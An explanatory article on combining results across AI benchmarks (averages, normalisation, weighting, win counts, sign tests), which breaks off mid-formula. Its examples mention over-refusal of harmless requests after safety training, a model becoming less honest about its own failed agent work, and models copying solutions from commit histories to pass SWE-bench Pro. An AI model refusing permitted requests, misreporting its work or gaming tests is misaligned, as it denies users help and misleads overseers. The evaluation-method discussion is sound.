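# Summarising results across many AI benchmarks: averages, win counts and hidden regressions

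## From a table of scores to a verdict

Developers and outside evaluators measure what AI models can do, and how they misbehave, by running them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that gives a model one score. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, so the items include exam questions, programming exercises and requests that a model ought to decline. Evaluators usually run a collection of benchmarks, called a suite, and report the results together. They or their readers must then use dozens of scores to judge, for example, whether a model is the best available or an update is fit to release. An aggregation rule, such as an average, a rank or a count of wins, turns many benchmark scores into one score or one ranking. Different rules can lead to different verdicts from the same scores, and a model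 that comes out ahead under any of them may still have become worse at something its users depend on.

### Items, metrics and scores

*Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), a formal language for writing benchmarks, defines a benchmark by three parts: a program that fixes the form of the inputs and outputs, a scoring function, and a dataset. The AI system being tested is separate from the benchmark, and a run joins the two. This separation lets an evaluator give the same test to two models, or to one model before and after a change, and attribute the difference in score to the model.

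An item is a single question or problem in the dataset. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes an item from a trial, which is one attempt at an item. Evaluators often run several trials per item because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Terms vary across the field, and the guide uses "evaluation" for what this text and many others call a benchmark.

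*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) combines the three steps from items to a score in a single formula: select the items, score the model on each, and aggregate the item scores. Usually the evaluator uses every item, gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and takes the mean. This mean is the model's accuracy, the share of items it got right. A model with 320 correct answers out of 400 has an accuracy of 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 0 to 100.

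Accuracy is one metric, or scoring rule, and it requires items with right and wrong answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists the well-known benchmarks that have such items: multiple-choice tests, mathematics problems with a definite final answer, and programming tasks that a single attempt passes or fails. Summaries and translations usually get a graded score for how closely they resemble a reference text, and a second language model often rates open-ended answers.

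The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) has 615 questions, each with a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. It reports two scores for the same answers, the average share of criteria met and the share of questions on which the answer met every criterion. Suppose each question had five criteria and a model went from meeting two of them to meeting four on every question. It would gain 40 points on the first score and none on the second.

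Metrics also differ in direction. A higher number is better for accuracy but worse for error rates and rates of toxic output. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for storing evaluation results that includes a field for direction, because 0.31 is a good result on a toxicity metric but a poor one on a programming test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a large evaluation known as HELM, measured how well models predict text in bits per byte, roughly the amount of information a model needs to encode each byte, so fewer bits mean better prediction. Meta's OPT model did worse on tweets in African American English, at 2.114 bits per byte, than on tweets in White English, at 1.506.

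Before combining metrics, an analyst has to convert them so that a higher score is better on every one. This is easy for a rate, which can be subtracted from 100. A model that produces toxic text on 6 per cent of items scores 94 for toxicity avoidance. Bits per byte has no natural maximum to subtract from, so combining it with accuracy requires the analyst to invent a scale, and the choice of scale will affect the combined result.

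The scores in a suite have usually been aggregated already. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) object to recording a result as just a model, a benchmark and a score, since most benchmarks have parts. They trace a reported 0.994 for OpenAI's GPT-5 on "MATH" to an accuracy figure that the comparison service Artificial Analysis published for the advanced-mathematics portion of a 500-problem version of the test. A reader who saw only the model, benchmark and score could easily mistake 0.994 for a result on the whole original benchmark.

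### The standard error of a score

A score also depends on which items happen to be in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on one such draw and the score the model would get on the whole pool. For items marked right or wrong it is

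SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. (For graded items, the analyst divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √n.) A model that gets 80 per cent of 400 items right has a standard error of 2 points. With 100 items it would be 4 points, so halving the error takes four times as many items. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 76 to about 84. If evaluators drew new sets of items over and over and computed the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the score on the whole pool.

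Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, ran six benchmarks on successive versions of the same models. The benchmarks range in size from 164 programming problems to 5,000 mathematics problems. At 80 per cent accuracy, the standard errors for these two are 3.1 and 0.6 points. A three-point difference on the programming test is therefore much weaker evidence than the same difference on the mathematics test, though the two look identical in a table. For this reason, Miller recommends printing the number of items and the standard error next to every score.

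The simple formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share a passage, and a model that misreads the passage is likely to miss several of them. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real results, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Whether a reader needs this kind of uncertainty depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly these questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of questions like them. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be sampled, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions without differing clearly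 on the population. Most people who quote a benchmark score want to know about the population. The standard error does not cover every way a score can mislead. For example, a model trained on the test questions may score higher than it would on new ones, and adding more items does not correct for that.

### From scores to a table, and from a table to differences

Running several models on a suite of benchmarks produces a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In practice, much of the table is empty. Liang and colleagues report that before HELM, the average model in their study had results on 17.9 per cent of the 16 core tests, and some prominent models had no test in common. They raised the figure to 96 per cent by running all 30 models themselves. Batzner and colleagues have since collected a little over 200,000 results from public sources, covering 22,235 models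 and 2,273 benchmarks. A complete table would have about 50 million cells, so these results fill at most about 0.4 per cent of it.

Two scores in the same column may not be comparable. Batzner and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 65B, for which sources using different evaluation software reported 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test, MMLU. OPT's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 79.1 to 30.2 per cent when Liang and colleagues put all the answer options in one prompt instead of giving each option its own prompt. Readers can rarely check for such effects, because 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in Reuel and colleagues' data lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run.

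The simplest table compares a model before and after a change. It has one row for each version, and the same evaluator can fill in both under the same conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that the scoring criteria and graders should always be the same on both sides of a comparison. Subtracting the first row from the second gives one difference per benchmark. If every metric is expressed so that higher is better, a positive difference is a gain and a negative one is a regression.

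### Three questions for one number

People use a summary of results across many benchmarks to judge which model is best, whether a change to a model helped overall, and whether anything got worse. These questions require different information, but people often use a single number to answer all three.

How models should be ranked depends on what the buyer wants them for. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, that a company is considering for work in coding and mathematics. Galleon leads by 65.5 to 63.0 on a benchmark of competition-style mathematics. Dreadnought leads by 86.7 to 83.6 on programming and by 78.0 to 75.3 on grade-school mathematics in several languages. Dreadnought wins two of the three benchmarks, but a firm that needed only competition-style mathematics would have little reason to care about those two results.

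Almost any change to a model raises some scores and lowers others. To judge whether the change helped overall, we have to decide how much a gain on one benchmark counts against a loss on another, such as how many points of mathematics make up for the loss of one point of privacy. A plain average counts them equally, whether or not anyone would have chosen that weighting.

Checking whether a model got worse at anything doesn't require weighing gains on some benchmarks against losses on others. The evaluator has to go through the differences one by one and decide which are too large to put down to chance. This may mean looking beyond the list of benchmark scores. In HELM, Liang and colleagues used several metrics on the same tests and found that on HellaSwag, better accuracy went with worse calibration, meaning a poorer match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A table of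 accuracies alone would have shown only the improvement. Sheng and Lu point out that a version with higher average accuracy can also fail items that its predecessor got right. In one of their examples, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one answered "howler monkey".

Averaging the differences cannot settle this last question, because the average change across twelve benchmarks is zero both when no score has moved and when six scores have risen by ten points and six have fallen by ten.

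### The running example

The rest of the discussion uses one set of invented numbers so that readers can check every calculation by hand and compare the methods on the same data. The numbers describe no real model and are not evidence about what safety training does.

A developer fine-tunes a language model for safety, training it further on examples chosen to make its behaviour safer. The developer runs the same twelve benchmarks before and after. All are scored from 0 to 100 and higher is better, so a benchmark such as toxicity avoidance has already had its scale reversed.

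| Benchmark | What a high score means | Items | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | The model refuses harmful requests even in wording designed to get round its refusals | 400 | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Prompt-injection resistance | It ignores instructions that an attacker has planted in a document or web page | 400 | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Truthfulness | It does not repeat common falsehoods | 800 | 58 | 60 | +2 |
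| Bias | It avoids stereotyped answers about social groups | 1,000 | 81 | 82 | +1 |
| Toxicity avoidance | It does not produce abusive or hateful text | 1,000 | 94 | 95 | +1 |
| Privacy | It does not disclose personal information | 400 | 75 | 76 | +1 |
| Sycophancy resistance | It keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees | 400 | 64 | 66 | +2 |
| General knowledge | It answers factual exam questions correctly | 1,000 | 80 | 81 | +1 |
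| Mathematics | It solves mathematical problems | 500 | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| Instruction following | It keeps to stated requirements such as length or format | 500 | 84 | 83 | −1 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | It helps with, for example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program | 400 | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| Honest reporting of its own failures in agent tasks | After working through a task with software tools, it admits what did not work | 200 | 70 | 58 | −12 |

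The fine-tuned model scores higher on nine benchmarks and lower on three, so the safety training was a clear success by win count. But it did harm when judged by the average score. The twelve scores add up to 896 before the training and 886 after it, so the mean fell by 10/12, or 0.83 points.

Both calculations are correct, but only the mean accounts for the size of the differences. The nine gains are one or two points each and total 13, while the three losses total 23, nearly all from the last two rows. A win count gives a one-point gain in privacy the same weight as a twelve-point loss in honest reporting. Using the mean, however, requires assuming that a point is worth the same on every benchmark.

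Neither "nine to three" nor "minus 0.83" shows where the model got worse. Only the list of differences shows that it now refuses many more innocent questions and has become less forthcoming about its own failed work. The list also shows a one-point fall in instruction following, which on 500 items may be due to chance.

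## Averages and how they let gains pay for losses

The arithmetic mean is the usual way to reduce a suite to one number. For k benchmarks with differences d₁ to dₖ,

mean change = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k.

In the running example, the mean falls by 0.83 points. The mean is compensatory because it depends only on the total, so a gain on one benchmark cancels an equal loss on any other, whatever the two measure. If mathematics had risen by 12 points instead of 1, the mean would have risen by 0.08 points, even though the fine-tuned model would still have been 12 points worse at reporting its own failures.

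Gains offset a loss more easily as the suite grows. A twelve-point loss on one benchmark lowers the mean of twelve benchmarks by one point, but the mean of sixty by only 0.2. An evaluator who adds benchmarks to get a fuller picture therefore also makes each regression harder to see in the average.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) make almost the opposite complaint in *The Benchmark Lottery*, that averaging is too hard on specialists because one poor result can rule out a model even if it excels at the task a user cares about. They liken the average to a logical "and", which requires success on every benchmark. That comparison fits a pass mark on every benchmark, or a ranking by each model's worst score, but not a mean, because a mean lets a model make up for a bad result if it gains enough points elsewhere.

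Some benchmarks don't let gains offset violations within a single task. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office workflows in simulated business software. The score for each task is the share of objectives the model completed, or zero if it violated any guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and that the model had to keep true. The benchmark score is the mean over all tasks, so a high score on one task can still offset a zero on another. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scores 68.5 per cent, although it completes every objective without a violation on only 41.6 per cent of tasks.

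### Medians and trimmed means

The median is the middle value when the differences are sorted, or the mean of the two middle values if there is an even number of them. In the running example, the sorted differences are −12, −10, −1, five values of +1 and four of +2. The sixth and seventh are both +1, so the median change is +1. The median describes a typical benchmark well but is unaffected by how far the extremes lie from the middle. Honest reporting could have fallen from 70 to 0 without changing the median.

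A trimmed mean drops the same number of values, g, from each end of the ordered list and averages the k − 2g that remain. The interquartile mean is the version that drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. For the running example, the result depends heavily on g:

| Values dropped from each end | Mean of the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary mean) | −0.83 |
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +1.00 |
| 3 (interquartile mean) | +1.17 |

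Each step removes one of the three losses together with a two-point gain. By the last row no regression is left in the calculation.

Dehghani and colleagues describe why researchers commonly report the median, a robust average, for agents that play Atari video games. A score of 1 usually means human-level play, but on a few games, such as Atlantis, agents score orders of magnitude above humans, and those games dominate the mean. These extreme values come largely from the scoring scale. When an evaluator compares two versions of a model, however, the extreme values may be exactly the regressions the evaluator needs to find, and a robust average removes them.

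### Ratios and the geometric mean

An analyst can also compare scores by ratio. If r is the score after the change divided by the score before it, then

geometric mean of ratios = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)^(1/k).

The geometric mean of the ratios for the twelve benchmarks is about 0.989, a typical proportional fall of 1.1 per cent. The arithmetic mean of ratios can give contradictory results. Suppose one score doubles from 20 to 40 while another halves from 40 to 20. The ratios of new to old scores are 2 and 0.5, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the new version looks 25 per cent better. But dividing old scores by new ones also gives a mean of 1.25, which makes the old version look 25 per cent better. The geometric mean is 1 whichever way the scores are divided.

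The geometric mean also penalises imbalance. Scores of 90 and 10 have an arithmetic mean of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. Gains can still offset losses, since a doubling on one benchmark cancels a halving on another, but a single score of zero makes the whole result zero. The result also depends on whether we measure successes or errors. Across the same twelve benchmarks, the geometric mean of the ratios shows a 1.1 per cent fall in scores but a rise of about 4.3 per cent in error rates (100 minus the score).

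### Putting benchmarks on a common scale

Normalisation means converting scores to a common scale before averaging them. Most versions have the form

normalised score = (score − low)/(high − low),

where the analyst chooses the values of "low" and "high". One point of the original score then counts for 1/(high − low), so a benchmark with a narrow range gets a larger effective weight, even if nobody meant to give it one.

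For multiple-choice tests, "low" is often the chance score, which a model would get by guessing. This is 25 per cent with four options and 10 per cent with ten. If the general-knowledge benchmark in the running example has four options per question, its scores of 80 and 81 become 73.3 and 74.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the one-point gain becomes 1.33 points. With two options per question, the gain would become 2 points. Dehghani and colleagues list the chance score among the features of a task that a plain average does not account for.

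Some scores have no natural minimum or maximum. An Elo rating, for example, is calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts the Elo rating from AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, with results outside that range set to the nearest limit. A gain of 90 Elo points is then worth 4.5 points out of 100, but it would be worth 9 if the divisor were 1,000.

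Headroom closed uses the old score as "low" and a perfect score as "high":

headroom closed = (after − before)/(100 − before).

It is the share of the old model's errors that the change removed, and −1 means that errors doubled. Its mean over the twelve benchmarks is about −0.075. Four of them show how much the choice of scale matters:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Points | Ratio | Headroom closed |
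|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity avoidance | 94 | 95 | +1 | 1.011 | +0.167 |
| Truthfulness | 58 | 60 | +2 | 1.034 | +0.048 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 90 | 80 | −10 | 0.889 | −1.000 |
| Honest reporting of its own failures | 70 | 58 | −12 | 0.829 | −0.400 |

Honest reporting regressed most in both points and ratios. Measured by headroom closed, the loss on harmless requests is two and a half times as large as the loss on honest reporting, because the model's failures on harmless requests doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. The one-point gain in toxicity avoidance also outweighs the two-point gain in truthfulness on this measure. The appropriate scale depends on how much harm the errors do. For example, a user who gets ten more refusals per hundred requests has the same ten extra refusals to deal with whether the old rate was 10 or 40 per cent.

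Dehghani and colleagues point out that a plain mean implicitly favours benchmarks with more headroom. In the running example, toxicity avoidance can add at most 6/12, or 0.5 points, to the mean, while truthfulness could add 3.5. They suggest the geometric mean as an alternative, but for scores like these it would widen the gap slightly, because a perfect result would multiply the toxicity score by only 1.06 and the truthfulness score by 1.72. Headroom closed gives every benchmark the same maximum gain of 1, but it is extremely sensitive near the top. On a 100-item benchmark, one extra wrong answer that lowers the score from 99 to 98 counts as −1.

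### One large gain in a real table

A recent safety method shows how much one benchmark can affect an average. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) builds on earlier findings that a small share of a language model's internal units, or neurons, is largely responsible for refusing harmful requests. Anyone who can edit the model can switch those neurons off. The paper's method, ABS-Align, disables them step by step while fine-tuning the model to prefer safe answers, so that other parts of the network take over their role, and then restores them at the end.

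To see whether this damaged general ability, they tested four models before and after on five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), MMLU (knowledge) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). They list the changes in points without averaging them. The last two columns here are simple means of their figures.

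| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | MMLU | HellaSwag | Mean of five | Mean without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00 | +9.14 | −1.50 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +0.72 | −1.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.67 | +14.26 | +3.00 | −0.37 | +2.32 | +3.11 | +0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.60 | +13.78 | +1.03 | −3.15 | −2.02 | +2.05 | −0.89 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.09 | +11.75 | −0.79 | +0.69 | −1.18 | +2.08 | −0.34 |

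All four models improve on the mean of five, and three of them get worse once TruthfulQA is out. On Gemma-2-2B, nothing except TruthfulQA went up. The exception, Llama-3-8B, has a loss of 3.67 points on science questions that its gains on WinoGrande and HellaSwag cover. (The raw scores that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko print elsewhere imply +2.83 for that model on WinoGrande, which would lower its last figure to 0.28.)

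Dashtbani and Dmitrienko were checking whether safety training had reduced the models' general ability, and they count honesty among the aims of that training. A gain on TruthfulQA is therefore better evidence that the training worked than that it did no damage. For their check, the mean without TruthfulQA is more informative than the mean with it, and the four separate changes are more informative still. There is also a case for including TruthfulQA, since truthfulness is useful. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko are also right that most of the other changes are small, some perhaps no more than chance.

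An average also does not reflect losses on benchmarks it leaves out. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested a rival method, Deep Refusal, on Llama-3-8B. The model's WinoGrande score rose from 64.33 to 69.38 and its HellaSwag score from 64.92 to 72.59, but the share of harmless prompts it refused rose from 5 to 48 per cent. They report those refusals under a separate heading from utility.

### Weights and near-duplicates

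A weighted mean multiplies each difference by a weight before adding, with weights that sum to 1. The plain mean gives each benchmark a weight of 1/k, so a subject with several similar benchmarks gets more total weight than a subject with one. If the developer in the running example added five more jailbreak tests and each rose by two points, the mean change would go from −0.83 to zero with no further change to the model.

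Dehghani and colleagues found this kind of double counting in VTAB, a suite of 19 image-recognition tasks. Two of the tasks use the same computer-generated pictures, one for counting objects and the other for estimating how far away they are. The distance task tends to rank models in the opposite order to the overall score, so the extra weight adds noise.

The usual remedy is to average within categories first and then across them. VTAB has seven tasks with ordinary photographs, four with specialist images such as medical scans, and eight about the structure of a scene. In a plain mean the scene tasks carry 42 per cent of the weight and the specialist ones 21 per cent, whereas grouping gives each category a third. Someone still has to draw the categories, however, and the running example shows how much that matters:

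| Categories | Mean change in each | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.83 |
| Security and harmful content (jailbreaks, prompt injection, bias, toxicity, privacy); honesty (truthfulness, sycophancy, honest reporting); usefulness (the other four) | +1.40; −2.67; −2.25 | −1.17 |
| The same, with security (jailbreaks, prompt injection) split from harmful content (bias, toxicity, privacy) | +2.00; +1.00; −2.67; −2.25 | −0.48 |

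Splitting a category cuts the measured harm by more than half. Gains in one category also still offset losses in another. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model results, gives the example of Mistral Large 4. It scored 26.0 on an Artificial Analysis index with four equally weighted categories, but its category scores ranged from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work. A model that scored 26 in every category would have had the same overall score.

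Leaving a benchmark out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Dehghani and colleagues tried this with SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, using the scores of about 55 models. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first, and nearly 60 different top-three rankings appeared.

### When an index changes its contents

The index that Raschka cites, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is a weighted mean whose benchmarks change several times a year. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, version 4.1.1 was current. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the launch figures, which put Astra at 61, level with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Within days Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.3:

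| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

Scores fell generally because the new tests are harder. If a benchmark with a weight of 10 per cent is replaced by one on which a model scores 50 instead of 90, the model's index score drops by four points. The order changed because the new tests separate the models differently. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science exam that the best models had saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents. Astra now led Sol by four points. Version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA and a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and Astra's lead grew to six points.

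Artificial Analysis (2026) published enough detail on the two OpenAI models to reconstruct most of that six-point lead. Each contribution below is a benchmark's weight multiplied by the difference between the two models' scores. The calculation uses the AA-Briefcase conversion for both Elo ratings, on the assumption that it also applies to GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations.

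| Component | Weight | Astra minus Sol | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding made-up answers | 5% | +41 points | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | +19 points | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about +90 Elo | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | +9 points | +0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | about −45 Elo | −0.2 |

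Two components supply about four of the six points, and the regression on GDPval-AA subtracts a fifth of a point. Another regression occurred within AA-Briefcase, where Astra's presentation rating fell while its combined rating rose. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from the index in version 5.0, from October 2026, so Astra's loss there stopped counting.

Artificial Analysis made these changes to bring the tasks closer to real work and to make the index harder to game, raising the share that relies on private questions or answers from 20 to 45 per cent. An index that never changed would also eventually stop distinguishing the best models. But readers then need the version number to interpret a score. Astra's new score of 53 is eight points below Sol's old score of 61, yet Astra is six points ahead of Sol on the current index. Even minor updates can change scores. For version 4.1.1, Artificial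 Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade answers and updated one dataset. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, gained 2.7.

### Missing scores

A missing score changes the contents of an average for one model only. Suppose that the developer in the running example has no result for honest reporting after the safety training, perhaps because the test software failed. There are several ways to carry on:

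| Treatment of the missing score | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Score available) | 74.67 | 73.83 | −0.83 |
| Average whatever scores each version has | 74.67 | 75.27 | +0.61 |
| Leave the benchmark out for both versions | 75.09 | 75.27 | +0.18 |
| Assume that the old score of 70 still holds | 74.67 | 74.83 | +0.17 |
| Count it as zero | 74.67 | 69.00 | −5.67 |

Averaging whatever scores are available is the easiest treatment and the worst of those that produce a gain, because the below-average score on honest reporting now lowers only the old version's average. The distortion can be much larger between different models. The untuned model in the example averages 89.3 on toxicity avoidance, instruction following and harmless requests, and 60.7 on truthfulness, prompt injection and sycophancy. If one developer published the first three scores and another published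 the last three, the same model could appear to differ by nearly 29 points.

Comparing models only on the benchmarks they all share removes this problem. However, the shared set shrinks as the number of models grows, and Liang and colleagues found prominent models with no core test in common. This method also cannot reveal a regression on a benchmark with a missing score, which is a particular concern if someone withheld the score because it was poor.

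Counting a missing result as zero makes sense when not finishing counts as failing the task. Artificial Analysis does this for AutomationBench-AA tasks that end in an error. When repeated connection failures have affected a model's results, Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times, manually reviews any remaining failures and withholds the affected results, because a zero would treat a connection fault as a lack of ability.

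## Counting wins and losses between two models

A win count compares the number of benchmarks on which one model beats another with the number on which it loses. In the running example, the fine-tuned model wins nine to three. The count uses only the direction of each difference, so the benchmarks don't need a common scale. The losses looked more or less severe depending on whether they were measured in points, ratios or headroom closed, but the count is nine to three on all three measures. An analyst can also count wins on benchmarks scored in bits per byte or Elo points without converting the scores to percentages.

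Win counts are also resistant to outliers. TruthfulQA made the mean change positive for all four ABS-Align models, but Gemma-2-2B had one win, three losses and a tie, and Qwen-3-4B had two wins and three losses.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives another reason to count wins. He compares learning algorithms over many data sets, which correspond to benchmarks here. He thinks we generally prefer an algorithm that does well on as many problems as possible, which a high average does not guarantee.

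### From "wins on most" to "better"

People often go further and argue that a model is better because it wins on most benchmarks. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Every win is real, and does not come from chance or faulty test items.
2. The wins and losses are of similar size.
3. The benchmarks are independent, so that each win adds new evidence.
4. The suite covers what matters.
5. The losses are tolerable.

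The count itself supports none of these.

### Could chance produce the count?

The sign test asks how often a count at least this lopsided would occur if the change had no effect on any benchmark. Each benchmark would then be as likely to rise as to fall, like a coin toss. (Demšar splits ties evenly between the two sides.) For k benchmarks, the probability of w or more wins is

P = [C(k, w) + C(k, w + 1) + … + C(k, k)]/2ᵏ,

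where C(k, w) is the number of ways to choose w benchmarks out of k. For nine wins out of twelve this is (220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or 0.073. This one-sided p-value is appropriate only if the analyst had ruled out in advance that the change could do harm. Safety training can do harm, so the analyst should also include counts equally lopsided in the other direction, which doubles the figure to 0.146. By the usual threshold of 0.05, nine to three is not significant, and the developer would have needed ten wins, for a two-sided p of 0.039.

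Demšar's table of the wins needed for significance is labelled two-tailed and lists nine out of twelve as enough at the 0.10 level. But its entries fit the one-sided test, so anyone using it for a two-sided test will declare significance too easily.

The individual wins are also weak evidence. If we treat the two runs as separate samples, none of the nine gains exceeds 1.96 standard errors, but the losses on harmless requests and honest reporting both do. Counting only significant results would therefore give no wins and two losses.

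Demšar argues against counting only significant wins, a practice he found in 4 to 16 per cent of the relevant papers each year at a leading machine-learning conference between 1999 and 2003. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B on all of 1,000 data sets, but never by a significant margin. Chance could explain any one of those wins, but hardly all of them. Both algorithms would have zero significant wins, so the count would leave out very strong evidence that A is better. Small gains can therefore be convincing together even when each is doubtful, although nine wins out of twelve are not enough.

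### Vote counting in medicine

Medical researchers have argued for decades about the same practice, which they call vote counting. It compares the number of studies that favoured a treatment with the number that did not. A meta-analysis instead combines the treatment's estimated effects across studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, calls vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable". A large and a small study can find the same benefit, but if the result is significant only in the large one, the small one counts as a failure to find a benefit.

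Adding studies can make this worse, a problem associated with the 1980s work of the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin. Suppose a treatment works, but each study is so small that it has only a 30 per cent chance of a significant result. The chance that most studies find a significant result is 4.7 per cent with ten studies and 1.7 per cent with twenty. McKenzie and Brennan cite a later proof by Hedges and Vevea that the chance of detecting the effect tends to zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

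Viechtbauer (2016) explains in lecture slides on meta-analysis that a significance test reflects the size of the effect multiplied by the size of the study, but readers usually want to know the size of the effect.

McKenzie and Brennan accept counting studies by the direction of their effect, with a sign test, when reviewers know little more than that direction. Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, advise against using a vote count alone unless none of the studies allows an effect size to be calculated. By that standard, a win count should almost never appear alone, because the benchmark scores used to count wins can also be subtracted to show the size of each difference.

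Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, criticises the sign test for assuming that every study has the same chance of a win. That assumption holds if the treatment does nothing, because every chance is then one half. Otherwise the chance depends on each study's size and true effect. In a hypothetical set of twelve studies, ten have a weak real benefit and a 55 per cent chance of a favourable result, and two have a strong real harm and a 5 per cent chance. The test would declare the treatment harmful about five times as often as beneficial, although both results would be rare (2.5 and 0.5 per cent). Nikolakopoulos concedes that his scenarios are extreme, but the running example also has many weak gains and a few strong losses.

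Nine out of twelve is therefore a poor estimate of the share of abilities that improved. If the twelve observed differences were exactly the true ones, and the developer drew fresh items for each version of the model, the small gains would often reverse by chance, but the two large losses almost never would. The fine-tuned model would win about 6.8 of the twelve benchmarks on average.

### Wins that come from faulty items

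A lead can also be too large to be due to chance and still not reflect ability, because some of the benchmark's tasks may be broken. SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can change real software projects, and uses hidden tests to decide whether the model's code passes. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review supervised by researchers marked 200 tasks as broken, and experienced software engineers marked 249. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

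Some hidden tests require implementation details that the instructions never mention, so correct solutions fail. Others check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The automated review put this second fault at 4.1 per cent of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers, who named it as a task's main problem more often, put it at 9.4 per cent (about 69 tasks). A two-point lead on the benchmark is only 15 tasks, so one model could win by passing more of the tasks with weak tests.

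The best public score had reached 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of tasks are broken, the sound ones can supply at most 70 points, so at least ten must come from broken tasks. A model may pass an unfair task by guessing the missing detail or by having seen the original project in training. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, judges 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable and suggests that passing them requires guessing what the maintainers wanted or memorising their code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

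Both models in a comparison are tested on the same broken tasks, so some of the error cancels. The error does not cancel if one model exploits the faults better, and the win count would then include a win that users never notice.

### Taking size into account

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test keeps some of the information about size that the sign test discards. The analyst sorts the differences by size, ignoring plus and minus signs, and ranks them from the smallest up. Differences of equal size share the average of their ranks. In the running example, six differences of one point share ranks 1 to 6, and four differences of two points share ranks 7 to 10:

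| Size of difference | Gains | Losses | Rank of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 points | 4 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 10 points | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 12 points | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The ranks of the gains add up to 51.5 and those of the losses to 26.5. If the training had no effect, we would expect about 39 each. With T as the smaller sum, Demšar gives the approximation

z = (T − k(k + 1)/4)/√(k(k + 1)(2k + 1)/24),

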